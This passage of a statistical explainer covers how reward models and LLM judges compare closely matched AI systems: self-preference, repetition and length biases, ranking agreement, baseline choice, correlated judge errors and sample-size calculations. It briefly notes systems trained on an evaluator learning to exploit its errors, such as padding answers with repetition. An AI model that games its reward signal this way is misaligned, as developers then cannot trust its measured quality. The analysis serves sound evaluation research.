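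Some self-preference remained after the control, especially on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects. The table shows the MMLU results for five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Chose its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 111 |
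| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points | 70 |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points | 66 |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |

The excess grows with model size, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that greater capability does not eliminate self-preference. But larger models give fewer wrong answers, so the bottom rows are based on few prompts. The pattern also varies by task. On a set of mathematics problems, the original measure fell by almost 99% on average. Chen and colleagues had found it helpful to have the judge reason step by step before its verdict, but here this reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others.

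The control matches two answers if both lost to the same rival, even though one may be much worse than the other. Roytburg and colleagues report that stricter matching gave similar results. For open-ended tasks, they used other language models to label the better answer, so labelling errors could affect the estimates.

The remaining bias is large enough to matter in a close comparison. Suppose the judge is the same model as A and picks A's worse answers 10 percentage points more often than it would pick an unrelated system's worse answers. If B is better on about half the prompts, A's share rises by about 5 points. With no other errors, a true share of 47% for A would appear as about 52%.

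### Repetition after the final answer

Remeli and Hardt studied whether such biases change the ranking of many models. They had 10 to 27 models answer each of five sets of questions with known answers, and asked a judge to choose between pairs of answers by picking the one it was more confident was correct. They then compared the judge's ranking of the models with their ranking by accuracy. On four of the five sets, only 6% to 9% of the pairs of models were in the wrong order.

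Correcting for style and for the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed the rankings. This is surprising because in almost 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to base its decision on something other than correctness.

Repetition is one influence. Some models fail to stop after their final answer and repeat a sentence or the whole question and answer. To test its effect on verdicts, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs of answers to reasoning problems and added three such repetitions to one answer in each pair. The judge, OpenAI's o3, originally picked answer A 65% of the time. Adding repetition to A cut that to 29%, while adding it to B raised it to 81%.

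Repetition strongly influenced the judge's choice when both answers were right or both were wrong, but made no significant difference when only one was right. Models that repeated themselves tended to be less accurate, so penalising repetition often helped the judge rank the models correctly.

These results are reassuring about rankings of clearly different models but are weaker evidence about close pairs. Before the main analysis, Remeli and Hardt removed models until every remaining pair differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy. They report that this had little effect on the overall correlation, but that is a weak check on close pairs (see the first section). All the questions had known answers, so the results may not apply to open-ended writing.

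Repetition could also raise a system's score under a reward model and lower it under an LLM judge. Training on reward models has led systems to pad their answers with repeated statements, while the judge in this experiment penalised text repeated after the final answer. Remeli and Hardt tested only LLM judges, so a developer would need to add repetition to some answers and rescore them to find out how it affects a particular reward model's scores.

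### Two variants of one model

Close pairs are often two variants of one model, such as the current version and a proposed update. Family preference matters less for these pairs because the judge is equally related to both variants, and any equal advantage cancels. Garg's results suggest that a judge also would not strongly favour a variant that shares its character. The biases to check first depend on what the developer changed.

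| Difference between the variants | Bias to check first | Evaluator at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training or selection using reward scores | Learned errors | That reward model, and others trained on similar votes |
| Training on a judge's verdicts | Learned errors | That judge, and reward models trained on its verdicts |
| Instructions about tone, detail or layout | Length and formatting | Both kinds |
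| Settings that control when an answer ends | Repetition and length | Both kinds, possibly in opposite directions |

Training on the evaluator is usually the most serious concern, because the variant can learn any error that raises its score, including errors nobody has identified. Length and formatting are the next most serious. Even a small change in instructions can alter them on every prompt, but the developer can measure the difference directly.

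In the 500-prompt example, moving 16 of A's wins under the reward model to B would put B ahead by 251 to 249. Suppose the developer made A by training B further on this reward model. Overoptimisation could then explain why A leads under the reward model while B leads under the judge, so the reward model's verdict deserves less weight. If the developer had instead trained B on the judge's verdicts, the same counts would give more reason to doubt the judge.

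## How often does changing the evaluator change the winner?

The biases described above can reverse the result when two systems are close. How often this happens depends on how far apart the systems are and which evaluators a developer compares. In a November 2026 study by Han and Kim, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the same winner for all 23 pairs of systems in the main test. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both reached a conclusion on 14 of those pairs, and they picked opposite winners for six of those 14.

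Most studies compare each evaluator with a ranking based on human votes instead of with another evaluator. The usual measure is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

If neither ranking has ties, the share of pairs they put in opposite orders is (1 − tau)/2. With a tau of 0.8, the two rankings disagree on 10% of the pairs. With a tau of zero, they disagree on half, as two random rankings would on average.

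Tau also limits how often two evaluators can disagree. They pick different winners for a pair only when exactly one of them disagrees with the human ranking. If both have a tau of 0.8, they disagree on anywhere from 0% of pairs, if they make all the same mistakes, to 20%, if they share none.

### Ranking 63 systems

JuStRank tests reward models and LLM judges on the same answers, which 63 systems gave to 500 difficult prompts. Gera and colleagues had eight reward models score the answers. Ten general language models also judged every answer in four formats: a grade from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", the probability of saying "yes" when asked if the answer is good, and a comparison with an answer from GPT-4. Counting each format separately, this gives 48 evaluators. The reference ranking came from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes.

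The best LLM judge and the best reward model agreed with the human ranking about equally well. Qwen2.5-72B, choosing among the five labels, had a tau of 0.83, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model about a ninth of the size, had a tau of 0.82. The weakest reward model reached only 0.64.

For LLM judges, the format mattered nearly as much as the model. Mistral Large had a tau of 0.81 with the five labels but 0.37 with the probability of "yes". Changing only the format would therefore have changed the winner in at least 22% of the pairs.

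Averaging scores instead of counting wins made no significant difference overall, but it can matter a great deal for a single judge. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 18 systems with 12 LLM judges. On one set of prompts, converting Llama-3.1-70B's grades into wins produced a tau of 0.73, while averaging them produced 0.40. Some open models gave most answers very similar grades, so the averages hardly separated the systems, while comparing grades prompt by prompt preserved small differences.

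JuStRank's evaluators all date from 2024 or earlier, so its leaderboard is a poor guide to which evaluator to use now. The human voters also judged different prompts and answers than the evaluators did, which may explain some of the disagreement between them.

### Exaggerated gaps and favoured systems

Two evaluators can agree on the winner but produce very different win rates. Gera and colleagues call an evaluator decisive if its win rates are further from 50% than those of human voters. They compared evaluator and human win rates for 968 pairs of systems, leaving out ties, and fitted an S-shaped curve with a single parameter, α. The table shows the curve's predictions.

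| Human win rate | Evaluator's win rate, α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 53% | 55% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

The eight reward models had values of α between 1.4 and 2.5. LLM judges ranged from 0.6 to 5.5, and a value of 0.6 pulls win rates towards 50%. The curve always passes through 50%, so decisiveness alone never changes the winner. But because decisiveness varies, a judge's 73% is not necessarily stronger evidence than a reward model's 65%, since the same pair could produce both.

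Gera and colleagues suggest two causes. Human voters have different tastes, which pulls human win rates towards 50%, and judges may rely on superficial signs that an answer comes from a strong system. Ties may also contribute, because leaving them out moves a win rate away from 50%, as the second section showed. The five-label format produces the most ties and some of the highest values of α.

System bias is more serious because it can change the winner. Gera and colleagues define it as the difference between an evaluator's win rates for a system and the human win rates, averaged over all of that system's opponents. They correct for decisiveness first, since a decisive evaluator would otherwise appear biased towards every strong system. Most evaluators favoured Athene-70B, and often ranked it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38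 among the evaluators.

For the evaluators with the highest tau, these biases had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across systems. A bias of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two closely matched systems. Switching evaluators would not always reveal the error, because many evaluators favoured the same systems.

### Five newer judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim used much newer judges and showed them the same answers that people had voted on. The answers came from 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems in 2025, and Han and Kim left out any battle that the voter had called a tie. They ran all five judges with the order swap. Before collecting the results, they registered the prediction that the median tau would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

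| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs ordered differently, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

Replacing Haiku with Luna would therefore change the order of at least 13 of the 36 pairs.

Luna's low tau is probably due largely to how it judged Anthropic's systems. Voters ranked the three Anthropic systems last, while Luna gave them a half-credit win rate 24.5 points higher than voters did. Luna is an OpenAI model, so this is not self-preference. Opus and Sonnet also gave Anthropic's systems higher win rates than voters did, by 10 and 7 points, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, where voters ranked it seventh. Haiku, also an Anthropic model, gave them a win rate 10 points lower than voters did.

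Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or the setting caused its poor match with voters. A developer who changes a judge's reasoning setting should treat the judge as a different evaluator until a test shows otherwise.

Nine systems are also too few to infer much from tau about the cause of the errors. Han and Kim simulated judges that made as many mistakes as the real ones, but at random, and each real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. The judges' uneven treatment of different companies' systems is better evidence of bias than the taus.

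### Repeating the comparison with a second judge

A developer without human votes may check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs where human votes showed a statistically significant winner. A judge reached a conclusion on a pair if its own result was also significant. Coverage is the share of the 23 pairs with a conclusion, and precision is the share of those conclusions that matched the human winner. With two judges, a conclusion counted only if both reached it.

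| Judges | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Flash-Lite | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Luna | 14 of 23 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 of 23 | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 of 23 | 7 of 8 (88%) |

Requiring two judges to agree raised average precision from 80% to 90%, but only because the second judge filtered out six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite did not improve precision, since both made the same single mistake. Requiring Luna to confirm Haiku's 23 conclusions would have eliminated 15 of them, and the remaining eight were no more reliable.

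If Haiku and Luna often reach opposite significant conclusions, they can't both match the voters, although the conflicts don't show which one is wrong. When they agree, their verdicts give no evidence that either is a poor judge.

More verdicts from the same judge do not solve the problem. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles for each pair and checked how often the samples favored the model that humans preferred. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite did so at least 95% of the time on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes needed samples of 50 or more to reach 95% on eight pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. But Sonnet did not reach 95% at any sample size on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

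The human reference is also imperfect, because each battle has only one vote. Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all picked a winner in 2,351 battles, and all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of them. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but three good judges would also disagree with a voter who had unusual taste. Unusual votes tend to cancel out when whole systems are compared, and there the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion. This suggests unusual votes explain a good part of the 15.8%.

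### A reward model trained on the reference votes

A reward model can do very well if its training votes come from the same source as the reference. In July 2026, Arena described AutoEval, its method of ranking new models with soft votes from a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. AutoEval takes prompts from recent battles, generates the new model's answers and uses the reward model to compare them with existing answers. It then combines these soft votes with human votes on the other models.

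To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and always when it was more than 15. Models within 5 points of each other were statistically indistinguishable in the human votes too.

These gaps are small. Arena's ratings follow the Elo scale, on which a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Leads of 5, 10 and 15 points correspond to win rates of 50.7%, 51.4% and 52.2%.

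Arena produced these figures itself, using its own votes as both the training data and the reference. They show that a reward model can predict which system Arena's voters will prefer, but not that it can predict which system is more accurate or better suited to a tax helpline. Arena also reports that its reward model predicts votes 8% to 10% more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5, which is less surprising because the model was trained specifically on those votes.

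The 90% figure may also slightly overstate AutoEval's accuracy on pairs 10 to 15 points apart. If it covers every pair more than 10 points apart, it includes the easy pairs more than 15 points apart, which would raise the average.

These thresholds refer to the gap in human votes, so a developer cannot apply them directly to a reward model's result. In the 500-prompt example, A's 53% win rate under the reward model would correspond to a 21-point lead in human votes if people agreed with the model, but the developer doesn't know whether they do.

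### Systems of similar strength

Gao, Liu and colleagues recalculated tau from pairs with similar human ratings to measure how much worse evaluators do on them. They kept only pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, so each pair still had a clear winner in the human votes.

Almost every combination of judge and method did sharply worse on the closer pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge and one set of prompts, tau fell by 0.25 for systems about 40 rating points apart, a gap that corresponds to a human win rate of about 56%. This means the judge put another 12 or 13 pairs in every 100 in the wrong order.

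In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) selected close pairs by the gap in automatic scores, which is the gap a developer sees. One evaluation they studied was AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares each system's answers with a fixed baseline's. The length-controlled version had a tau of 0.87 with the human ranking over all pairs, but only 0.20 for systems within two points of each other. Humans preferred the higher-scoring system in only about 60% of those close pairs. For Arena-Hard, a similar evaluation with harder prompts, tau fell from 0.77 to 0.21. According to Xu, Gaur and colleagues, recent papers report improvements of about two points.

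Some of this decline would occur with any evaluator, because the human votes barely separate some pairs of systems with close automatic scores. Gao, Liu and colleagues excluded such pairs and still found a sharp decline, so uncertainty in the human ranking does not fully explain it.

If two evaluators each named the right winner for 60% of close pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 48% of those pairs. The real rate is probably lower because evaluators often make the same mistakes. Even so, disagreement on a close pair would not be a sign that something unusual had gone wrong.

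### Changing the baseline

When developers compare systems through a shared baseline, changing the baseline can change the winner even if the judge stays the same. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 systems, including itself, on AlpacaEval's prompts.

| Opponent | GPT-4o's win rate | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate |
|---|---|---|
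| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 72% |
| Each other | 50% | 50% |

GPT-4o leads if Llama is the baseline and GPT-4-Turbo leads if Claude is, although a direct comparison is even.

One possible cause is non-transitive preferences, where the judge prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed such a cycle on 4.0% of prompts when the three systems clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts regardless of how much the systems differed in strength.

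When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged win rates over all prompts and both answer orders, no cycles remained among the 20 systems. The reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo therefore comes from uneven margins against different opponents, not from a cycle.

A reward model's win counts can form a cycle across prompts, even though its scores put the answers to each prompt in a single order. Suppose it ranks systems A, B, C from best to worst on a third of the prompts, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two-thirds of the prompts. Average scores can't form a cycle, because each system has only one average.

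The strength of the baseline also affects the ranking. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) had five judges compare every pair among 22 systems on 750 prompts, for a total of about 866,000 comparisons. It then calculated the ranking with each system as the only baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau with the human ranking was 0.58 when the baseline was Qwen3 32B but only 0.32 when it was o3, the strongest system.

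The o3 model was a poor baseline because it beat every other system on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two systems both lose to the baseline on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of them is better. A very weak baseline causes the same problem because both systems beat it. Systems of middling strength therefore made the best baselines.

Choosing the best baseline instead of the worst raised tau by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When the judges compared every pair directly, the gap in tau between the best and worst judge was 0.18, so the choice of baseline can matter at least as much as the choice of judge.

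Rankings based on human votes also depend on the baseline. Xu, Gaur and colleagues used a public set of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes to rank systems by their win rates against a single opponent. Across ten opponents, tau with the official ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. Sampling error explains part of the disagreement, because each ranking used only the votes that involved one opponent.

Comparing every system with every other reduces the problem. Xu, Ruis and colleagues did this and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which raised tau with the human ranking from 0.82 to 0.86. Using several baselines requires fewer comparisons, but the evidence for it is mixed. WildBench, another automatic evaluation, averages results against three baselines. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found that this gave a tau of 0.46 for systems within two points of each other, while no single baseline gave a tau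 above zero. But it takes three times as many comparisons as a single baseline, and when they mixed baselines in AlpacaEval without adding comparisons, they found no consistent improvement.

With only two systems, a developer can avoid the issue by comparing them directly, which also takes half as many judgements as comparing each with a baseline.

### Replacing a judge with a newer version

Developers often have to change judges because a provider updates or withdraws a model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on answer pairs with known labels. Across three datasets, this gave 18 upgrades to the next size or release. Only two improved accuracy significantly, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up.

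Larger judges were not always more accurate. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was right on 76.9% of pairs and the smallest on 77.9%. The best judge also differed between datasets, so a developer can't assume that the best judge on one test will be the best for another kind of prompt.

The study measured accuracy on single verdicts and didn't rank systems. Equally accurate judges can still pick different winners. Two judges that are each right on 86% of pairs could disagree on as many as 28% of them if they were never wrong on the same pair.

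### Does agreement show that the evaluators are right?

Suppose the reward model and the judge in the 500-prompt example had both picked A. Their agreement would be weaker evidence for A if evaluators tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each evaluator picks the right winner for 80% of similar pairs of systems. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are right on 70.4% of pairs and both are wrong on 10.4%. When they agree, they are then right 87% of the time, only 7 percentage points better than one evaluator alone.

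A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for LLM judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' answers were compared with the majority answer from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39.

Kohli converts this correlation into an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey sampling. With k judges and an average correlation of φ:

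effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation, φ, would never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/φ, or about 2.6. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers and one is known to be better, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

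The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the sentence questions, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best. On RewardBench, the majority vote was right on 92.7% and the best judge on 95.5%. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges had a tau of 0.78, below the 0.89 of Haiku and Flash-Lite. A panel therefore protects a developer who might otherwise pick a poor judge, but it may do worse than the best judge, which can't be identified without reference labels.

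Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the sentence questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. On the other 681, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. But if the judges' errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little, lowering the correlation by only about 0.05 compared with two judges from the same company. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

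Running the same judge repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeated verdicts from one Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 or more on a difficult dataset. Taking the majority of five verdicts instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. MiniMax's correlations were lower, at 0.66 to 0.71, but still too high for voting to help much.

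Unanimous judges can also disagree with people about open-ended answers. Han and Kim cite Arena's self-preference study, in which the voter agreed with twelve unanimous judges in only 60.6% of cases. Since each case had a single vote, some of those disagreements may reflect unusual voters.

None of these panels included a reward model. A reward model trained on human votes might make different mistakes from an LLM judge, in which case agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than agreement between two judges. But it may share some of a judge's biases, such as a preference for length or formatting. JuStRank's 48 evaluators included both kinds, and most of them overrated Athene-70B. A developer who compared it with a slightly better system could have found several evaluators that agreed on the wrong winner.

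## How many comparisons does a close pair need?

The 500 prompts in the example are only a sample of what users might ask, so the lead under either evaluator could be luck. The standard error measures how far a result typically falls from the one the same evaluator would give with unlimited prompts. Many published comparisons leave it out. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

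### The standard error of a win-loss difference

Give each prompt a score of +1 if A wins, −1 if B wins and 0 for a tie. The average score is the win-loss difference, d. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. A win or a loss has a square of 1 and a tie has a square of 0, so the average square is the share of comparisons with a winner, D. Averaging over N prompts divides the variance by N:

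standard error of d = √((D − d²) / N)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of d. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the evaluator's long-run result.

| Evaluator | D | d for A | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.00 | +6.0 points | 4.5 points | +6.0 ± 8.7 |
| LLM judge | 0.61 | −5.0 points | 3.5 points | −5.0 ± 6.8 |

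Both intervals include zero, so neither evaluator shows a winner. If the reward model had no overall preference, it would still give one system a lead of 30 or more in about 18% of samples. For the judge, a lead of 25 or more would occur in about 15%. These percentages are p-values, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

The half-credit win rate is 50% plus half of d, so its standard error is half as large as d's. Under the judge, A's rate is 47.5% ± 3.4 points. The usual formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/N), would give ± 4.4 points, which is too wide because it assumes that every prompt produces a full win or a full loss. For average reward scores or soft votes, the standard error is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences divided by √N.

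### Do the two evaluators really disagree?

Two results that are not significant can still differ significantly from each other. To check, the developer subtracts the judge's score from the reward model's score on each prompt. The average difference is 11 points, the gap between +6 and −5. The scores differ by one on the 195 prompts that the judge called ties and by two on the 105 where the two picked opposite winners, so the average squared difference is (195 + 4 × 105)/500 = 1.23. The standard error is √((1.23 − 0.11²)/500), or 4.9 points.

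The evaluators therefore differ by 11.0 ± 9.7 points, with a p-value of about 2.6%. They measurably disagree, although neither has established a winner.

The subtraction has to be done prompt by prompt to remove the variation the evaluators share. They picked the same winner on 200 prompts and opposite winners on only 105. Combining the two standard errors as if the evaluators had judged different prompts would give 11.0 ± 11.1 points, which is not significant. The two intervals also overlap, so checking for overlap would miss the disagreement too.

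The result means that the two win-loss differences would probably still differ with unlimited prompts, but both evaluators could still favour the same model. The interval includes a true gap of 2 points, so the long-run results could be +3 and +1, both in A's favour. As shown earlier, nearly half of the observed gap comes from the judge's ties rather than from opposite verdicts.

### The sign test and the dispute over ties

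The usual test for counts of wins and losses is the sign test, which treats each decided comparison as a coin toss. With a few dozen or more decided comparisons, the test statistic is approximately:

z = (W − L) / √(W + L)

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. For A under the judge, z is −25/√305, or −1.43.

The number of ties does not appear in this formula. *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests* (Dey, Manjourides and Randles, 2019) illustrates this with a study of a drug's effect on heart rate. Heart rate rose in 15 patients, fell in three and stayed the same in two, which gives a p-value of 0.75%. Ten more patients with no change would have left the p-value the same.

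Statisticians have argued for decades about how to handle ties. *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties* (Bian, McAleer and Wong, 2010) traces one alternative to Dixon and Mood, who in 1946 added half the ties to the wins and compared the total with N coin tosses. In the example, B would have 262.5 wins out of 500, and the p-value would rise from 15% to 26%. The test becomes less sensitive because it treats ties as coin tosses, although they add no variation to the score. Many textbooks therefore drop ties. Putter and Hemelrijk proved in the 1950s that assigning ties to the two sides at random is no better than dropping them.

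Bian and colleagues propose a test that keeps the ties and estimates their frequency from the data. It helps in very small samples. With ten pairs, a 40% chance of a win, a 10% chance of a loss and a 50% chance of a tie, their test detected the difference 31% of the time, compared with 19% for the sign test. In large samples, their statistic reduces to the formula for z above once the tie rate is estimated, so a developer with hundreds of prompts can use either test, although they argue that theirs has an advantage there too.

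Dey and colleagues object instead that a tie is often evidence of no effect. They prefer to test whether the typical patient changed, which requires more than half of all patients to change in the same direction. With 12 unchanged patients, their test gives a p-value of 57% for the heart-rate data. They accept that dropping ties is right when the question is which kind of change is more common.

That is normally the developer's question, so the sign test is appropriate for deciding whether one system wins more often. But its p-value doesn't measure the size of the lead. With 140 wins and 165 losses, the p-value is 15% whether there are 195 ties or 9,695, but A trails by 5 points in the first case and by a quarter of a point in the second.

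### Sample sizes for close pairs

A test can easily miss a real difference if there are too few prompts. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on language-system evaluation, defines statistical power as the probability of a significant result when the systems do differ. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. To reach it at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 so that 80% of samples pass that line. Solving for N gives:

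N = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated before rounding. The table shows the number of prompts required.

| True win-loss difference | Half-credit win rate | Prompts without ties | Prompts with 40% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 51% | 19,620 | 11,770 |
| 5 points | 52.5% | 3,130 | 1,880 |
| 10 points | 55% | 780 | 460 |
| 20 points | 60% | 190 | 110 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. For a wide gap, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of self-preference in medical evaluation, needed only about 114 comparisons to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power.

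With 500 prompts and no ties, a true difference of 5 points has only about a 20% chance of producing a significant result, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two systems are equal. Soumik similarly advises interpreting a non-significant difference on 400 examples as no evidence of an effect at that sample size, rather than as no effect.

The developer should enter in the formula the smallest difference that would change the decision. The observed difference is a poor substitute because it is uncertain. If the reward model's true lead were the 6 points observed, confirming it would take about 2,170 prompts, but the interval for the observed lead runs from −2.7 to +14.7 points.

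#### Do ties raise or lower the number?

In the table, ties reduce the number of prompts needed because the win-loss difference stays fixed while the scores vary less. If the win rate among decided comparisons stays fixed instead, ties increase the number needed. A system that wins 55% of decided comparisons leads by 10 points without ties but by only 6 points with 40% ties. The number of prompts needed then rises from 780 to 1,300, because the developer still needs about 780 decided comparisons.

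The right calculation depends on what the ties replace. If they replace guesses that would have split evenly, d stays the same and fewer prompts are enough. More prompts are needed if the ties replace a random selection of informative verdicts, because d shrinks.

*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons took more data to stabilize when ties were frequent. In one of its tests, 88% of comparisons were ties. At that rate, it would take about 6,500 prompts to confirm a 55% win rate among the non-tied comparisons.

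Choosing the number of comparisons from a decided win rate also depends on guessing the tie rate correctly. *The power of the sign test given uncertainty in the proportion of tied observations* calculated power for 64 clinical-trial scenarios in which the tie rate was uncertain. In 46 of them, power fell below the intended 80%. A developer can estimate the tie rate from a small pilot and then plan for a higher rate.

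### What more prompts cannot fix

The sample sizes above are for detecting the evaluator's own preference. If the evaluator makes mistakes, detecting the true difference takes more prompts. Suppose a judge never calls ties and is right 75% of the time whichever system's answer is better. By the error formula given earlier, the measured lead is half the true lead. A true difference of 10 points appears as 5, so the number of prompts required rises from 780 to 3,130. A true difference of 5 points appears as 2.5, which takes about 12,550 prompts to detect.

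Unequal accuracy is worse because it can reverse the result. An evaluator in an earlier example put A's share of wins at 47% when the true share was 52%. With 2,500 prompts, its verdicts would show a significant win for B about 86% of the time. Adding prompts narrows the interval around the wrong value, which may be why larger samples did not help some of the judges that Han and Kim tested.

Even a judge that agrees closely with people can produce false positives. Arawjo's simulations show that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many of them. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias can produce a significant result. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a finding that looked highly significant but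 was false.

### Related prompts

The standard error formula assumes that each prompt adds independent evidence. Prompts written from one template, or several questions about one document, tend to favour the same system. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If the 500 prompts were 100 templates with five variants each, and r was 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2. The 500 prompts would then contain as much information as 227 independent ones, and the reward model's margin of error would grow from 8.7 points to about 13.

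Even a small correlation between questions in the same group can greatly increase the number needed when groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models in the ranking differed by 6.6 percentage points. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap. But the gap was concentrated in particular subjects, with a correlation of 0.036 within a subject. Allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions.

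This correction is appropriate if the developer wants to use the 14 subjects to draw conclusions about others that the test doesn't include. It is too severe if users will ask about exactly these subjects in these proportions, because the subjects are then not a random sample.

### Randomness in answers and verdicts

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text at random, according to probabilities it has calculated, so the same system can answer a prompt well on one run and badly on the next. LLM judges can also give different verdicts on the same comparison. When Han and Kim ran each comparison three times, the share that received the same verdict every time ranged from 81% for GPT-6 Luna to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

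Repeating the runs reduces this noise, but running 500 prompts four times gives a less precise result than running 2,000 different prompts once. Suppose 40% of the variance in the reward model's results came from randomness in the answers and 60% from differences between prompts. Generating four answers per system for each prompt and averaging the results would cut the margin of error from 8.7 points to 7.3. No number of repetitions could reduce it below 6.8 points, whereas 2,000 different prompts would reduce it to 4.4. The developer should average the repetitions for each prompt first and then use the number of prompts as N. An order swap likewise produces one result per prompt, even though it takes two judgements.

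#### Coupled generation

Another way to reduce noise is to run both models with the same random seed, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) do in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. When the models calculate similar probabilities, they then tend to choose the same words, so fewer differences between their answers come from chance.

Suppose every prompt has one good and one bad answer, and A gives the good one 60% of the time and B 50%. The table shows what happens when the models generate answers independently and when shared randomness makes A give the good answer whenever B does.

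| | Independent | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 30% | 10% |
| B wins | 20% | 0% |
| Ties | 50% | 90% |
| Win-loss difference | +10 points | +10 points |
| Decided win rate for A | 60% | 100% |
| Prompts for 80% power | about 385 | roughly 70 |

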